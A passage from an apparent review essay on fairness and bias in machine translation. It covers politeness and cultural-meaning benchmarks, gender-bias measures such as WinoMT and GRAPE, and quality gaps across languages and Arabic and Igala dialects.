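Havaldar and colleagues' remedy, RASTA, gives the LLM examples of how native speakers express the same degree of politeness. It uses embeddings, here of whole texts instead of single words. For polite messages from English into Japanese, it works as follows:

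1. Average the embeddings of polite English texts, of polite texts by Japanese writers, and of polite English texts translated into Japanese by machine.
2. Calculate the shift from the English average to the native Japanese one, and subtract the shift from the English average to the translated one. The English average cancels out, which leaves the difference between real and translated polite Japanese.
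3. Move the embedding of the new English message by this difference, and find the five native Japanese texts closest to the result.
4. Put these five texts in the prompt, along with the message's politeness score, and ask the LLM for a translation at the same level.

With RASTA, GPT-4's average correlation for politeness rose from 0.53 to 0.70, and for translations into Japanese from 0.39 to 0.70. Telling GPT-4 to preserve politeness raised the average to 0.60, so a good part of the gain needed no special method. RASTA also has an advantage in this test because its examples come from the same collection of texts that trained the scoring models. Bilingual speakers preferred RASTA to the simple instruction 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality, although they agreed little with each other. RASTA made translations worse with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 11B, which copied information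 from the examples into its translations. On the intimacy texts, an automatic quality score fell from about 86 to 63 out of 100.

### Seven ways to lose a cultural meaning

*From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CulT-Eval, a collection of 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations. Each contains an idiom, a slang term or another expression whose meaning depends on a particular culture. The largest group, with 2,512 sentences, covers idioms, proverbs and other figurative language. Another 2,399 concern social life, such as institutions and festivals, and 1,594 concern material things such as food and clothing. The rest deal with nature and the seasons (833) or religion and philosophy (621).

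To build it, the researchers had GPT-5 search subtitles, literature, news and official publications for likely sentences. Human annotators then removed unsuitable ones, marked the cultural phrase in both languages, and wrote a one-sentence explanation of it. Han and colleagues distinguish seven ways in which a translation can get such a phrase wrong:

| Error type | What happens to the phrase | Invented example |
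|---|---|---|
| Omission | It disappears | "They sow after *Gǔyǔ*" (Grain Rain, a date in the farming calendar) becomes "They sow" |
| Literalization | The words survive but the idiom is lost | *Mōyú* (to slack off at work) becomes "touch fish" |
| Sense error | The system picks the wrong meaning | *Guānxihù* (someone who got in through connections) becomes "business contact" in a story about nepotism |
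| Neutralization | A general term replaces a specific one | *Kàng* (a heated brick bed) becomes "bed" |
| Mis-substitution | A misleading equivalent from the reader's culture replaces it | *Gāokǎo* (the national university entrance exam) becomes "the SAT" |
| Pragmatic shift | The social relationship changes | A pupil's respectful *Wáng lǎoshī* ("Teacher Wang") becomes "Wang" |
| Over-interpretation | The translation adds explanation or judgment | *Hóngsè lǚyóu* ("Red Tourism", visits to revolutionary sites) becomes "propaganda tours" |

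Annotators gave each faulty translation a single label. If several applied, they followed a fixed order from omission to over-interpretation. This avoids double counting, but a translation that neutralized a term and also made it rude would count only as neutralization.

Han and colleagues then checked how closely standard scores match human judgments of whether the cultural phrase was translated correctly. They report correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 30.2 for BLEU, 22.4 for chrF++, 44.5 for COMET and 68.4 for their own measure, ACRE. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 9% for BLEU, 20% for COMET and 47% for ACRE.

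The standard scores detect omissions but largely miss literalization and over-interpretation, because those translations can still share most of their words with the reference. BLEU does not detect neutralization, and COMET detects it only partly. A developer who relied on these scores could therefore make a system culturally blander without seeing any drop in the scores.

ACRE uses an LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, and works in two stages:

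ACRE = V × (α × fidelity + β × clarity)

*V* is 1 if the translation matches the annotators' explanation of the phrase and 0 otherwise, so a fluent translation with the wrong meaning scores zero. The LLM then grades fidelity to the source and clarity for a reader who knows nothing about Chinese culture. The weights α and β depend on the kind of phrase, because a translation must refer to the same institution as the source but can reword an idiom if it keeps the effect.

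The comparison with COMET is somewhat unfair. ACRE evaluates the phrase that the human annotators judged and uses a written explanation of the right answer, whereas COMET scores whole sentences without one. In a separate test on one model's translations, removing the explanation lowered ACRE's correlation from 0.88 to 0.62. Giving the same explanation to an ordinary LLM judge would show how much the rest of ACRE's method adds.

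ACRE also seems to conflict with the list of errors. A translation scores higher on ACRE if it adds a short explanation, such as "*kang*, a heated brick bed", but the list counts added cultural background as over-interpretation. Presumably only excessive explanation should count as an error, but someone has to define what is excessive.

Some of the human judgments are also debatable. One sentence describes a person as *chī ruǎn bù chī yìng*, literally "eats soft but not hard". The reference translation is "amenable to coaxing but not coercion", and the annotators rejected a version in which the person responds "better to persuasion than force". The rejected version is weaker than the original, but many readers would accept it. One of the benchmark's own references translates the proverb "A good horse doesn't turn back to graze" as "A good man never looks back once he has moved on", which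 removes the horse and the grass and looks a lot like neutralization.

CulT-Eval shows where cultural meaning gets lost, but not whether Chinese culture fares worse than others. Testing that would require a similar set of English phrases translated into Chinese. If systems mistranslated "it's not cricket" as often as *mōyú*, the problem would be a general weakness with idioms, and it would be harder to argue that the systems are biased against Chinese speakers.

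### Accurate translations that are still biased

In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) conclude that a translation can be both accurate and biased. They had LLMs with downloadable weights translate from a range of languages into English, and compared the results with human reference translations. Their program flagged a translation if a sensitive word or name appeared in only one of the two versions and the overall similarity of the versions was below 0.75. The lists of sensitive words included "nurse", "church", "rice" and "tea".

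The program raised 1,902 flags, and an LLM judge agreed with 928 of them. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 1,439 translations, of which the program had flagged 1,145. They found bias in 313 of the flagged translations and in none of the others, so nearly three quarters of the program's flags in the sample were false alarms. In one false alarm, the translation of an Estonian sentence had "be successful" where the reference had "win".

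The method is also badly suited to the question because it ignores translations that closely resemble the reference, which are the ones most likely to be accurate. It could easily miss a wrong "she" in an otherwise perfect sentence. The program found 220 cases of bias in translations from Gujarati and only 46 in those from German, but poor translations fall below the 0.75 similarity threshold more often, so part of the difference may reflect translation quality. Gujarati speakers would still have reason to complain of unequal service.

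A comparison with a reference translation also cannot show where a bias came from. In one example, the reference for a Russian sentence has a "church" on a riverbank, while the LLM's version has a "temple". The human annotators called this religious bias. But the Russian word *khram* can refer to either building, and Sayeedi and colleagues do not print the original sentence with the example. If it said *khram*, the LLM chose clumsily between two dictionary meanings, and the reference translator chose better. In another example, a translation from Kazakh has "Jesus" instead of "Christ", which the annotators thought played down the religious meaning. Whether the LLM did that depends on which name the Kazakh text uses.

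*Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) includes a Turkish sentence that mentions someone in connection with child care without specifying the person's gender. The English translation uses "she". This is grammatically correct, and the person may be a woman, but the system added a stereotype that is absent from the original, as anyone who can read both sentences can confirm.

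If a Turkish author writes that only women should look after children, an accurate translation keeps the author's prejudice. Evaluators can distinguish this from bias added by the translation system by changing one detail of the source at a time. If replacing child care with engineering changes "she" to "he" in the translation while the Turkish pronoun stays the same, the system is adding the gender.

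## Fairness to the people a text describes

If a translated hospital letter refers to a woman doctor as a man, she may never find out or have a chance to correct it. Researchers have studied this kind of harm mainly through gender errors, because the grammar of many languages makes them easy to check.

If a text reveals a person's gender, a system should translate it correctly as often for women as for men. If the text doesn't reveal it, fairness depends on what the system does by default. A system can do well in one case and badly in the other, so researchers measure them separately.

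### When the text reveals the gender

The standard test is WinoMT, a challenge set (test sentences built to isolate one difficulty) that Gabriel Stanovsky and others published in 2019. Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A program finds the word for that person in the translation and identifies its grammatical gender. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which this gender matches the pronoun's. If the program detects no gender, the translation counts as wrong. The 2019 scores are out of date because developers have replaced the systems tested, but researchers still use the sentences.

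They also calculate two gaps:

gender gap = accuracy for men − accuracy for women

stereotype gap = accuracy for stereotypical pairings − accuracy for counter-stereotypical pairings

The stereotype gap is measured by comparing 1,584 of the sentences, which pair an occupation with the stereotypical pronoun, such as a housekeeper with *she*, with another 1,584 that use the opposite pronoun.

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, ran WinoMT on translations from English into Italian. Llama 2, a general-purpose LLM from 2023, got the gender right for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women, a gap of 57.5 points. TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained further for translation, scored 72.9% and 52.0%, a gap of 20.9 points. Most of the reduction came from better results for women, but about a fifth came from worse results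 for men. The stereotype gap barely changed, at 24.7 points for Llama 2 and 26.2 for TowerInstruct.

Publishing only one of the gaps can hide a serious bias. A system that made everybody masculine would score 50% on both the stereotypical sentences and the others, because each set contains as many men as women. Its stereotype gap would be zero and its gender gap 100 points. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) give only the stereotype gap for the eight LLMs they tested with WinoMT in seven languages. OpenAI's o4-mini had the smallest gap in every language except German, and its gaps ranged from 12.1 points in Spanish and Russian to 21.0 in German. Llama 3.1 8B had gaps of 39.1 to 57.3 points, larger in all seven languages than those of a related model an eighth of its size. Bigger models are evidently not always fairer, although a weak model can also have a small gap because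 it makes many errors in both sets.

Accuracy has a further weakness, which is that a system can be right by luck. Manna and colleagues give this pair of sentences:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

The Italian should have *la bibliotecaria* in the first sentence and *il bibliotecario* in the second. A system that always writes *la bibliotecaria* gets one of the two sentences right, as does a system that always writes *il bibliotecario*. Each has an accuracy of 50% without using the pronoun at all. Minimal pair accuracy is the percentage of such pairs in which a system gets both sentences right, so both systems would score zero.

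By this measure, TowerInstruct's overall accuracy falls from 58.6% to 36.7%, and Llama 2's falls from 48.9% to 13.1%. mBART, an older network built only for translation, scored 38.5%, so the newer LLMs had no advantage here. Nearly three quarters of the pairs that Llama 2 got right involved occupations associated with women. Llama 2 could refer to a librarian as a man, but it never used the feminine *la meccanica* for a mechanic, possibly in part because the word also means "mechanics".

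Chatbots still make such mistakes. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in November, includes an example that ChatGPT produced in July 2026. The English sentence was "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante*, as it did when the sentence had *she* instead of *he*.

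The example also shows why some failures are hard to interpret. *Il governante* normally means a ruler, so a translator would need a different word for a male housekeeper, such as *domestico*. *He* could also, just possibly, refer to the cook, in which case the sentence doesn't indicate the housekeeper's gender. Some failures on WinoMT may therefore be mistakes about whom a pronoun refers to.

Translation systems seem to make fewer errors on less artificial sentences. For *ConGA*, a linguist marked the gender of every person mentioned in an existing collection of English sentences and in their Italian translations. Where the English made the gender clear and the Italian expressed it, TowerInstruct translated 8 of 112 women as men and none of 173 men as women. mBART got the gender wrong for 25 of 113 women and 2 of 167 men. These error rates are much lower than those on WinoMT, but almost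 all the errors still affect women.

### When the text gives no clue

To find out what a system does without a clue, Manna and colleagues replaced *he* and *she* in WinoMT with *they*, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They call the result prior bias, meaning the gender that a model assumes when the text gives none:

masculine prior bias = masculine forms / (masculine forms + feminine forms)

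The formula leaves out translations in which the program detects no gender. A system that used neutral wording for 95 of 100 sentences and the masculine for the other five would have a masculine prior bias of 100%, so reports of this figure need to include the number of neutral translations.

Texts often give no clue to a person's gender. In the English half of *ConGA*, 909 of the 1,559 references to people did not reveal a gender, although this count includes words like *I* and *you*. When TowerInstruct's Italian translations gave these people a gender, it was masculine 215 times (86%) and feminine 35 times.

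Developers have tried many remedies, including rewriting the output and adding training sentences with the genders swapped. A 2025 review by Savoldi and others of a decade of research, which Manna and colleagues cite, found that such methods worked only partly and were hard to apply to modern systems. In the March study, however, instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and good responses) appeared to help in both situations. TowerInstruct had a masculine prior bias of 75.2%, compared with 85.3% for Llama 2, and it also made better use of pronouns.

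The November study complicates this. Manna and colleagues tested three translation models and the two general-purpose models they were built from, this time in Italian, Spanish, French and German. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four languages.

| Model | Made from | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 12.9–20.4% | 81.4–87.3% |
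| TowerInstruct | Llama 2 | 33.3–46.5% | 73.3–77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | – | 10.2–23.9% | 83.7–87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | Gemma 2 | 43.2–72.2% | 69.1–78.1% |
| TowerPlus | Gemma 2 | 64.3–87.0% | 89.1–92.8% |

All three translation models used pronouns far better than the models they were built from. TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 also became less likely to assume a person is a man. TowerPlus used pronouns best of all, but its masculine default was stronger than Gemma 2's in every language. The two studies do not contradict each other, since TowerInstruct's results are much the same in both. But the March finding came from a single family of models and does not hold for further training in general. It is unclear why TowerPlus's masculine default did not weaken too, because its developers used largely the same training procedure as TowerInstruct's.

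An experiment on the models' internals helps explain how one model can show both results. The attention mechanism works through hundreds of small units called heads. Manna and colleagues identified the heads that drew most on *he* or *she* while the model was producing the occupation and its article. They then set the output of the top few heads to zero and checked which article the model preferred in sentences it had previously got right.

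With four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 heads switched off, 74.3% of the correct feminine choices in Italian flipped to masculine, but only 9.5% of the masculine ones flipped to feminine. TowerPlus was more robust. Losing seven heads flipped 27.2% of its feminine choices and 0.6% of its masculine ones. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. It looks as though these models start from the masculine and need *she* to pull them away from it, while *he* has little work to do. (The masculine could also depend on other parts of the network that the experiment left alone.)

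Better use of pronouns helps a woman only if her pronoun appears in the text. Dr Novak's job reference contains no pronoun, so she would not benefit, and TowerPlus would be more likely than before to refer to her as a man.

### Matching the workforce

Choosing the masculine form over 90% of the time is hard to defend, but the right alternative is less obvious. Suppose women make up 60% of pharmacists, and a system has to translate "The pharmacist called this morning" into German about 100 different pharmacists. German has *der Apotheker* for a man and *die Apothekerin* for a woman. The system could use the feminine form 60 times, avoid gender, show both forms or ask the user.

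To match a profession that is 60 per cent women, a system translating references to 100 pharmacists into German would write *die Apothekerin* 60 times and *der Apotheker* 40 times. Readers would then get an accurate picture of the profession as a whole, but the system would get many individuals' gender wrong. Because it has no information about each person's gender, it would on average be right for 36 of the 60 women and 16 of the 40 men, or 52 people in total. Writing *die Apothekerin* every time would raise that total to 60, but all 40 men would be described as women.

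Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, use labour statistics as a yardstick for a system's totals, which seems a better use for them. Their measure, GRAPE, compares the share of masculine forms *p* with a reference share *r*:

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

If a system made 90 of the 100 pharmacists masculine, its score would be (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.25, so it would have used the masculine 125% more often than men's share of the workforce would justify. Measured against an even split, the score would be 0.8. Someone has to decide whether the system should aim for the ideal of equal representation or match the actual workforce.

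Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 9,805 short English texts about people in 436 occupations without revealing their gender. Experts checked the texts, and six systems translated them into Greek and French. Between 79% and 98% of the gendered translations were masculine. Google Translate had the highest share, in Greek, while Claude's translations were about 94% masculine in French and 96% in Greek.

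On average, the systems also gave 293 of the occupations the same gender in every text, whatever else the text contained, and only about 30 occupations were close to balanced. They mostly translated midwives and nurses as feminine, and visual artists and high school teachers as masculine. In French, most systems made more than 80% of secretaries masculine, although over 90% of the people in that line of work in France are women, so it is difficult to excuse the systems as simply reflecting the labour market. Their choices matched gender stereotypes slightly better than employment figures, but the stereotype ratings date from 1975, so that comparison deserves less weight.

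Murillo and colleagues made a similar comparison for Basque. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences, had systems translate them into Spanish and French, and compared the results with figures from the Basque employment service. The correlation between the share of feminine forms for an occupation and the share of women in it was highest for GPT-5 in Spanish, at 0.487, and was only 0.066 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adapting a larger Llama model to Basque raised its correlation in Spanish from 0.215 to 0.409, so training on the language may help. A high correlation would not prove that a system is fair, because a system could make 90% of nurses and 99% of builders masculine and still rank the two occupations correctly.

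GRAPE can mislead too, when the reference share is small. Across all the systems, housekeepers scored 23.4 in Spanish and receptionists 7.7, which suggests that housekeepers fared three times as badly. But only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so a score of 23.4 means that about 85% of the translations were masculine. For receptionists, 10.7% of whom are men, 7.7 works out at about 93%. (The published score for cashiers, 6.9, is above the highest value that the formula allows for them, so there is a mistake somewhere in these figures.)

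Labour statistics raise problems even as a benchmark for how a system translates gender. A German text about a pharmacist in Kenya could be compared with Kenyan figures or German ones. Where an occupation has few women because employers kept them out, a system that matches the figures reproduces that imbalance in its translations. The statistics also usually count only men and women, so a system that matched them perfectly would still give a non-binary pharmacist the wrong gender every time.

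### Neutral wording

A German translator could avoid the problem by writing *Die Apotheke hat heute Morgen angerufen* ("The pharmacy called this morning"). This sounds natural, misrepresents none of the 100 pharmacists, and works just as well for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. It is slightly less specific, since anyone at the pharmacy might have called. The same substitution doesn't work for "The pharmacist smiled", which has to refer to a person. Some German writers would use *Apotheker\*in*, which is meant to include everybody, but many readers dislike it.

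Some languages allow neutral wording much more often than others. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) wrote 510 English sentences that do not reveal the person's gender, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". They had DeepL, Google Translate and two LLMs (GPT-4o and EuroLLM) translate the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, and labelled the results by hand. Excluding the sentences with *their*, on average 67% of the German translations, 72% of the Greek and 74% of the Spanish were masculine. There were no neutral translations in Greek and very few in German and Spanish.

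Hackenbuchner and colleagues classed between 60% and 75% of the Dutch translations of job titles as gender-neutral, depending on the system. Most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form in ordinary use, and the researchers counted a title as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for all genders. When they tried using GPT-4o to label the translations, it labelled most of the same ones masculine. The human labels are more trustworthy, but they are based on a dictionary, and a reader who sees *chauffeur* may still picture a man.

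Stereotypes had some influence on which gender the translations used. Jobs done mostly by men, or by both men and women, were translated as masculine about nine times in ten in Greek, German and Spanish, whatever the adjective. For jobs done mostly by women, the adjective mattered more, and "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely.

Thirty of the sentences contained *their*, as in "The assistant finished their work." The writer may not know the assistant's gender, or the assistant may be non-binary. Hackenbuchner and colleagues accepted only neutral translations of these sentences, and the systems produced almost none in Greek, German or Spanish. GPT-4o used masculine forms for 83% of these people in German and 87% in both Greek and Spanish. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes read *their* as a plural and turned one firefighter into several. Even in Dutch, where the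 pronoun rarely affects the job title, three of the four systems often wrote *zijn* ("his") or *haar* ("her"). A neutral English description of a non-binary person could therefore become gendered in all four languages.

Neutral wording is a poor choice when the gender is known. If the English sentence is "The pharmacist finished her shift", a translation that hides her gender leaves out information the writer chose to include.

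### Offering both forms, or asking

When a text doesn't give a pharmacist's gender, an app could show two German translations, one with *der Apotheker* and one with *die Apothekerin*, and let the user choose. The app then doesn't have to guess, and users learn that there is a choice to make, which many would not have known. The translations would have to be labelled by gender in the user's language, since somebody who can't read German can't tell which is which.

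Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues object that offering both masculine and feminine translations works only where a system can show more than one output, and that the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of people whose gender is unknown. A text about one pharmacist has two versions, but a text about ten people has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That is too many to display, though an app could let the user set each person's gender separately, which takes only ten choices. Subtitles and live speech are harder because audiences have no time to choose. Masculine and feminine versions also leave out non-binary people unless the app adds a neutral one.

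LLMs can already offer some gender alternatives on request. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender", its masculine default nearly disappeared. In Greek, 47% of the alternatives were masculine and 50% feminine. In German, 29% were masculine, 29% feminine and 16% neutral. The neutral share stayed at about 1% in Greek, so asking doesn't overcome a shortage of neutral forms. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.4 to 3.8 versions per sentence, without a consistent method, and some versions changed only the wording of "finished the work", not the gender. EuroLLM, a much smaller model, mostly failed to provide usable translations. The test covered only 30 sentences, and current models may well do better than GPT-4o, which is now old.

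The remaining option is to ask the user, "Is the pharmacist a man or a woman, or should the translation avoid saying?" Only asking can supply the missing fact, and it gives a non-binary person the best chance of being described accurately. But the user may not know the pharmacist, and may answer with the same stereotype the system would have used. Some people would also rather not have an acquaintance tell an app about their gender. And a website that translates thousands of customer reviews overnight has nobody to ask.

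A system that has to produce a single gendered form will misdescribe some people whichever form it uses. Most apps could reasonably use neutral wording where it reads naturally and show labelled alternatives where it doesn't. Asking the user about a person's gender is worth the trouble for documents that can affect that person's life, such as a job reference or an asylum application.

### Names, ethnicity, religion and age

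Inferring a person's gender from their name is risky. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. The guidelines in *ConGA* treat a person's gender as ambiguous if only their name is known, because naming customs vary and a name may not match the person's pronouns. They make an exception for well-known public figures whose gender is documented.

Murillo and colleagues also tested whether the gender of the people in a text affects the quality of its translation. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, made a masculine and a feminine version of each (Cristina became Cristian, for example), and compared the translations into Basque with human references. Most differences were small and could have been due to chance. In sentences with names, two systems did relatively better with women's names when translating from Spanish, and four did relatively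 better with men's names when translating from English. With 15 systems, two source languages and two quality scores, the test involved 60 comparisons, so a few significant results would turn up even if names made no difference. The samples were also small, with names in fewer than 80 sentences in each language.

None of these tests changes a person's ethnicity, religion or age to see whether the translation changes too. HALF, by Mekky and colleagues, varies ethnicity in its tests of medical questions and hiring, and both ethnicity and age in its tests of film recommendations, but only gender in its tests of translation. It classes translation as a moderate risk, but notes that medical and legal translation would belong in the severe category.

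Sayeedi and colleagues included religious terms in their search for sensitive words, but the search produced so many false positives that it is weak evidence about how systems treat religious people. Systems could be biased against religious groups in ways that a test of grammatical gender would not detect. For example, a system might use the informal *du* for a cleaner called Mehmet and the polite *Sie* for one called Michael, or choose a harsher word for "protester" when the protesters are Muslim. Researchers could check for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the name or the religion.

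## Fairness between languages, dialects and speakers

About two million people in Nigeria speak Igala. Someone who needs a consent form in Igala will probably get a worse machine translation than someone who needs it in Spanish, even if neither translation misrepresents anybody. Fairness here concerns quality of service, or how well a system works for the people who rely on it, whatever their language or dialect. Few people would defend this gap as an ideal, but there is disagreement about what a developer with a limited budget should do about it.

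### Equal scores, a minimum, or the greatest benefit

Suppose a developer has to choose between three versions of a system that translates from English into Igala and Spanish, which has about 500 million native speakers. Experts have rated the translations out of 100, and a rating means the same in both languages.

| Version | Spanish | Igala | Average per language | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
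| A | 92 | 30 | 61 | 91.8 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 70 | 89.8 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |

A developer who insisted on equal scores would have to choose version C, which is no better than B for Igala speakers and far worse for everyone else. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, call equal accuracy a desirable long-term goal but warn that insisting on it can lead developers to choose a model that is worse overall. Measures of inequality have the same weakness. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, would give version C a perfect score of 0.

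The developer could instead aim for the greatest total benefit. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) estimates how the benefits of language technology are spread across languages and individuals. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies a measure from this line of work to Indian languages. It can be written as:

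M = Σ (n^τ × u) / Σ n^τ

For each language, *u* is the system's performance as a share of the best possible, and *n* is the number of speakers. An exponent *τ* of 1 gives every speaker equal weight, while 0 gives every language equal weight. Version A scores higher when *τ* is above about 0.42, and version B scores higher below that. The choice of *τ* can't be justified from the formula alone. The 2022 paper uses 1 because it aims to measure the benefit to people.

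That is a good reason, since it is people who need consent forms. But it will nearly always favour larger languages. With 250 Spanish speakers for every Igala speaker, a two-point gain in Spanish outweighs even a rise from 0 to 100 in Igala. The calculation also assumes that every point is worth the same. Going from 90 to 92 might fix a few clumsy phrases, while going from 30 to 50 might turn a misleading form into one that a patient can mostly follow. Choudhury and Deshpande point out that anyone who thinks of a language as a group of people should measure how useful the system is to them, which accuracy on a standard test does not show.

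Choudhury and Deshpande favour a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, which is to choose the model whose lowest score is highest. If two models tie, the developer compares their second-lowest scores. This rule can change which model is chosen. In one set of published results on a reasoning test, models trained on Spanish, Greek or Turkish examples did best on average, but the model trained on Swahili examples was the best choice when judged by lowest score.

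Taken literally, though, the rule would require choosing a system that scored 31 in both languages over version A, which would sacrifice 61 points in Spanish to gain one in Igala. Setting a fixed minimum avoids this trade. The developer decides what quality a given use requires, tries to bring every language up to that level, and only then considers the number of speakers. Igala might never reach the level needed for consent forms, because it has so little text to train on. If so, the developer should say this and advise against using the system for Igala consent forms. It could still offer Igala for menus, where a poor translation is often better than none.

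Some critics of multilingual models accept gaps in quality between languages that reflect the work people have put into a language, for example by creating training data, but not gaps that come from luck, such as a language's similarity to English. This seems hard on Igala speakers, who had little say in where companies and universities spent their money.

### Why scores are hard to compare

The example assumed that a rating of 50 means the same in Spanish and Igala. The automatic scores that developers mostly use are not comparable across languages in this way. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests this directly. The researchers started with 102 English sentences and their human translations into nine languages, and had GPT-4o insert serious errors into the translations, such as a missing phrase or a wrong meaning. Native speakers rejected unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest to make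 translations with one to five errors each. A translation with three serious errors should get about the same score in Lao as in German.

The spread between languages is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For COMET, the spread was 2.5% for translations with one error and 7.6% for those with five. For xCOMET, a related measure that also marks errors, it rose from 10% to 29%. The scores therefore vary most between languages when translations are bad, and bad translations are probably more common in languages with little data. COMET-style measures are also trained on human ratings, which do not exist for every language. Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Sinhala, four of the nine languages, had none of the detailed error ratings that developers use for this training.

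The proposed remedy is to put each language on a common scale:

z = (score − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measure's scores for translations in that language with known numbers of errors. With this adjustment, COMET's ranking of artificial systems across the nine languages agreed slightly better with the known error counts (the rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93). If a developer instead calculated μ and σ from its own system's output in each language, the adjusted scores would average zero in every language and would not show any real gap between them.

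The method is limited because the errors are artificial, and losing one phrase may do more damage in one language than in another. It also needs good human translations and native speakers to check the errors, and both are scarce for the languages where the gaps are probably largest.

### What an average hides

Even within Arabic, an average can hide which speakers are served poorly. *The First Shared Task on Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four teams translated short banking queries between six dialects. The organisers scored the translations with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into fragments uniformly. Because the dialects share many words, they also scored unchanged copies of the source sentences. The table shows the two leading teams, Thakaa and ALEXIS.

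| Target dialect | Thakaa | ALEXIS | Copying the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 36.47 | 13.53 | 13.96 |
| Lebanese | 34.98 | 14.68 | 17.32 |
| Moroccan | 24.32 | 33.59 | 8.90 |
| Palestinian | 20.48 | 29.35 | 10.94 |
| Saudi | 26.55 | 37.55 | 12.34 |
| Tunisian | 16.44 | 27.23 | 5.11 |
| All dialects, equal weight | 26.54 | 25.99 | 11.43 |
| All sentences pooled | 28.40 | 25.84 | 12.81 |

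Thakaa won with a pooled score of 28.40. Pooling gives more weight to dialects with more test sentences, and the test had 705 sentences to translate into Egyptian but only 158 into Tunisian. Thakaa's two best dialects, Egyptian and Lebanese, made up nearly 40% of the sentences. When each dialect counts equally, Thakaa's score falls to 26.54 and its lead over ALEXIS shrinks from about 2.6 points to 0.6. Thakaa scored only 16.44 in Tunisian, and ALEXIS did better in four of the six dialects, which neither average shows.

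Thakaa still does better than ALEXIS by most of the standards above. Its lowest score is higher, and weighting the scores by number of speakers would increase its lead, because Egypt has more people than the other five places combined. Yet ALEXIS is the better choice for a bank in Tunis, though not for one in Cairo. ALEXIS's Egyptian and Lebanese output scored lower than the untranslated source, possibly in part because its developers used synthetic training data for those two dialects.

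The Tunisian score is not strictly comparable with the Egyptian one either. Tunisian differs more from the other dialects, so copying the source earns only 5.11 points there. Thakaa's smallest gain over copying is on Palestinian (9.5 points, compared with 11.3 on Tunisian). ALEXIS's score of 27.23 on the same Tunisian sentences is better evidence of a gap, because it shows that a much higher score was possible. However, ALEXIS had the advantage of training on material from the same family of banking queries as the test.

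### The wrong kind of Arabic

El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that spBLEU can penalise good dialect translations, because it compares each one with a single reference and dialect spelling is not standardised. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark errors in six LLMs' translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. They scored each translation out of 100, deducting points for the number and seriousness of its errors relative to its length. These scores had a correlation of only 0.289 with spBLEU, so spBLEU accounted for about 8% of their variation.

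Human ratings and spBLEU can rank dialects differently. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spBLEU was higher for translations into Egyptian (26.1) than into Emirati (19.8), but the annotators gave Egyptian 72.3 and Emirati 83.1. Human scores are not perfectly comparable across dialects, since each dialect had its own annotators and some may have been stricter. Still, strictness seems unlikely to explain all of the larger gaps, such as the one for Fanar, a model built for Arabic, which scored 78.3 in Emirati and 6.5 in Moroccan.

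The most common error, 904 of the 6,113, was using Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety found in news and official writing, instead of a dialect. In another 539 cases, the model used the wrong dialect. A Moroccan who asks for a casual message to a friend and gets formal Arabic may understand every word, but the message will sound stiff. Errors of dialect or register made up 82% of errors in translations into Mauritanian Arabic. A check of meaning alone would miss most of them.

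### One dialect or several

Developers might reduce such gaps by training on several dialects. Etuh and Jiya (2026) tried this for Igala in *Dialect Matters*. They collected 1,137 translated sentences from native speakers, including more than 60 versions of "Bring water", and recorded each speaker's dialect. They trained a small model on 444 sentences in Idah, the prestige dialect. Its BLEU score was 13.2 on Idah, 11.5 on Ankpa, 9.1 on Ogugu and 8.5 on Ibaji. A second model, trained on 899 sentences from all the dialects, scored 11.66.

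Etuh and Jiya conclude that fairness between dialects requires mixed training. That may be true, but their results do not establish it. The mixed set had about twice as much data, so any improvement could have come from the extra sentences. They also do not report the mixed model's score for each dialect, so it is unclear whether Ibaji speakers gained anything. The Idah model's four scores average about 11.7 when weighted by the number of sentences collected in each dialect, so there is no sign that mixing improved the overall result.

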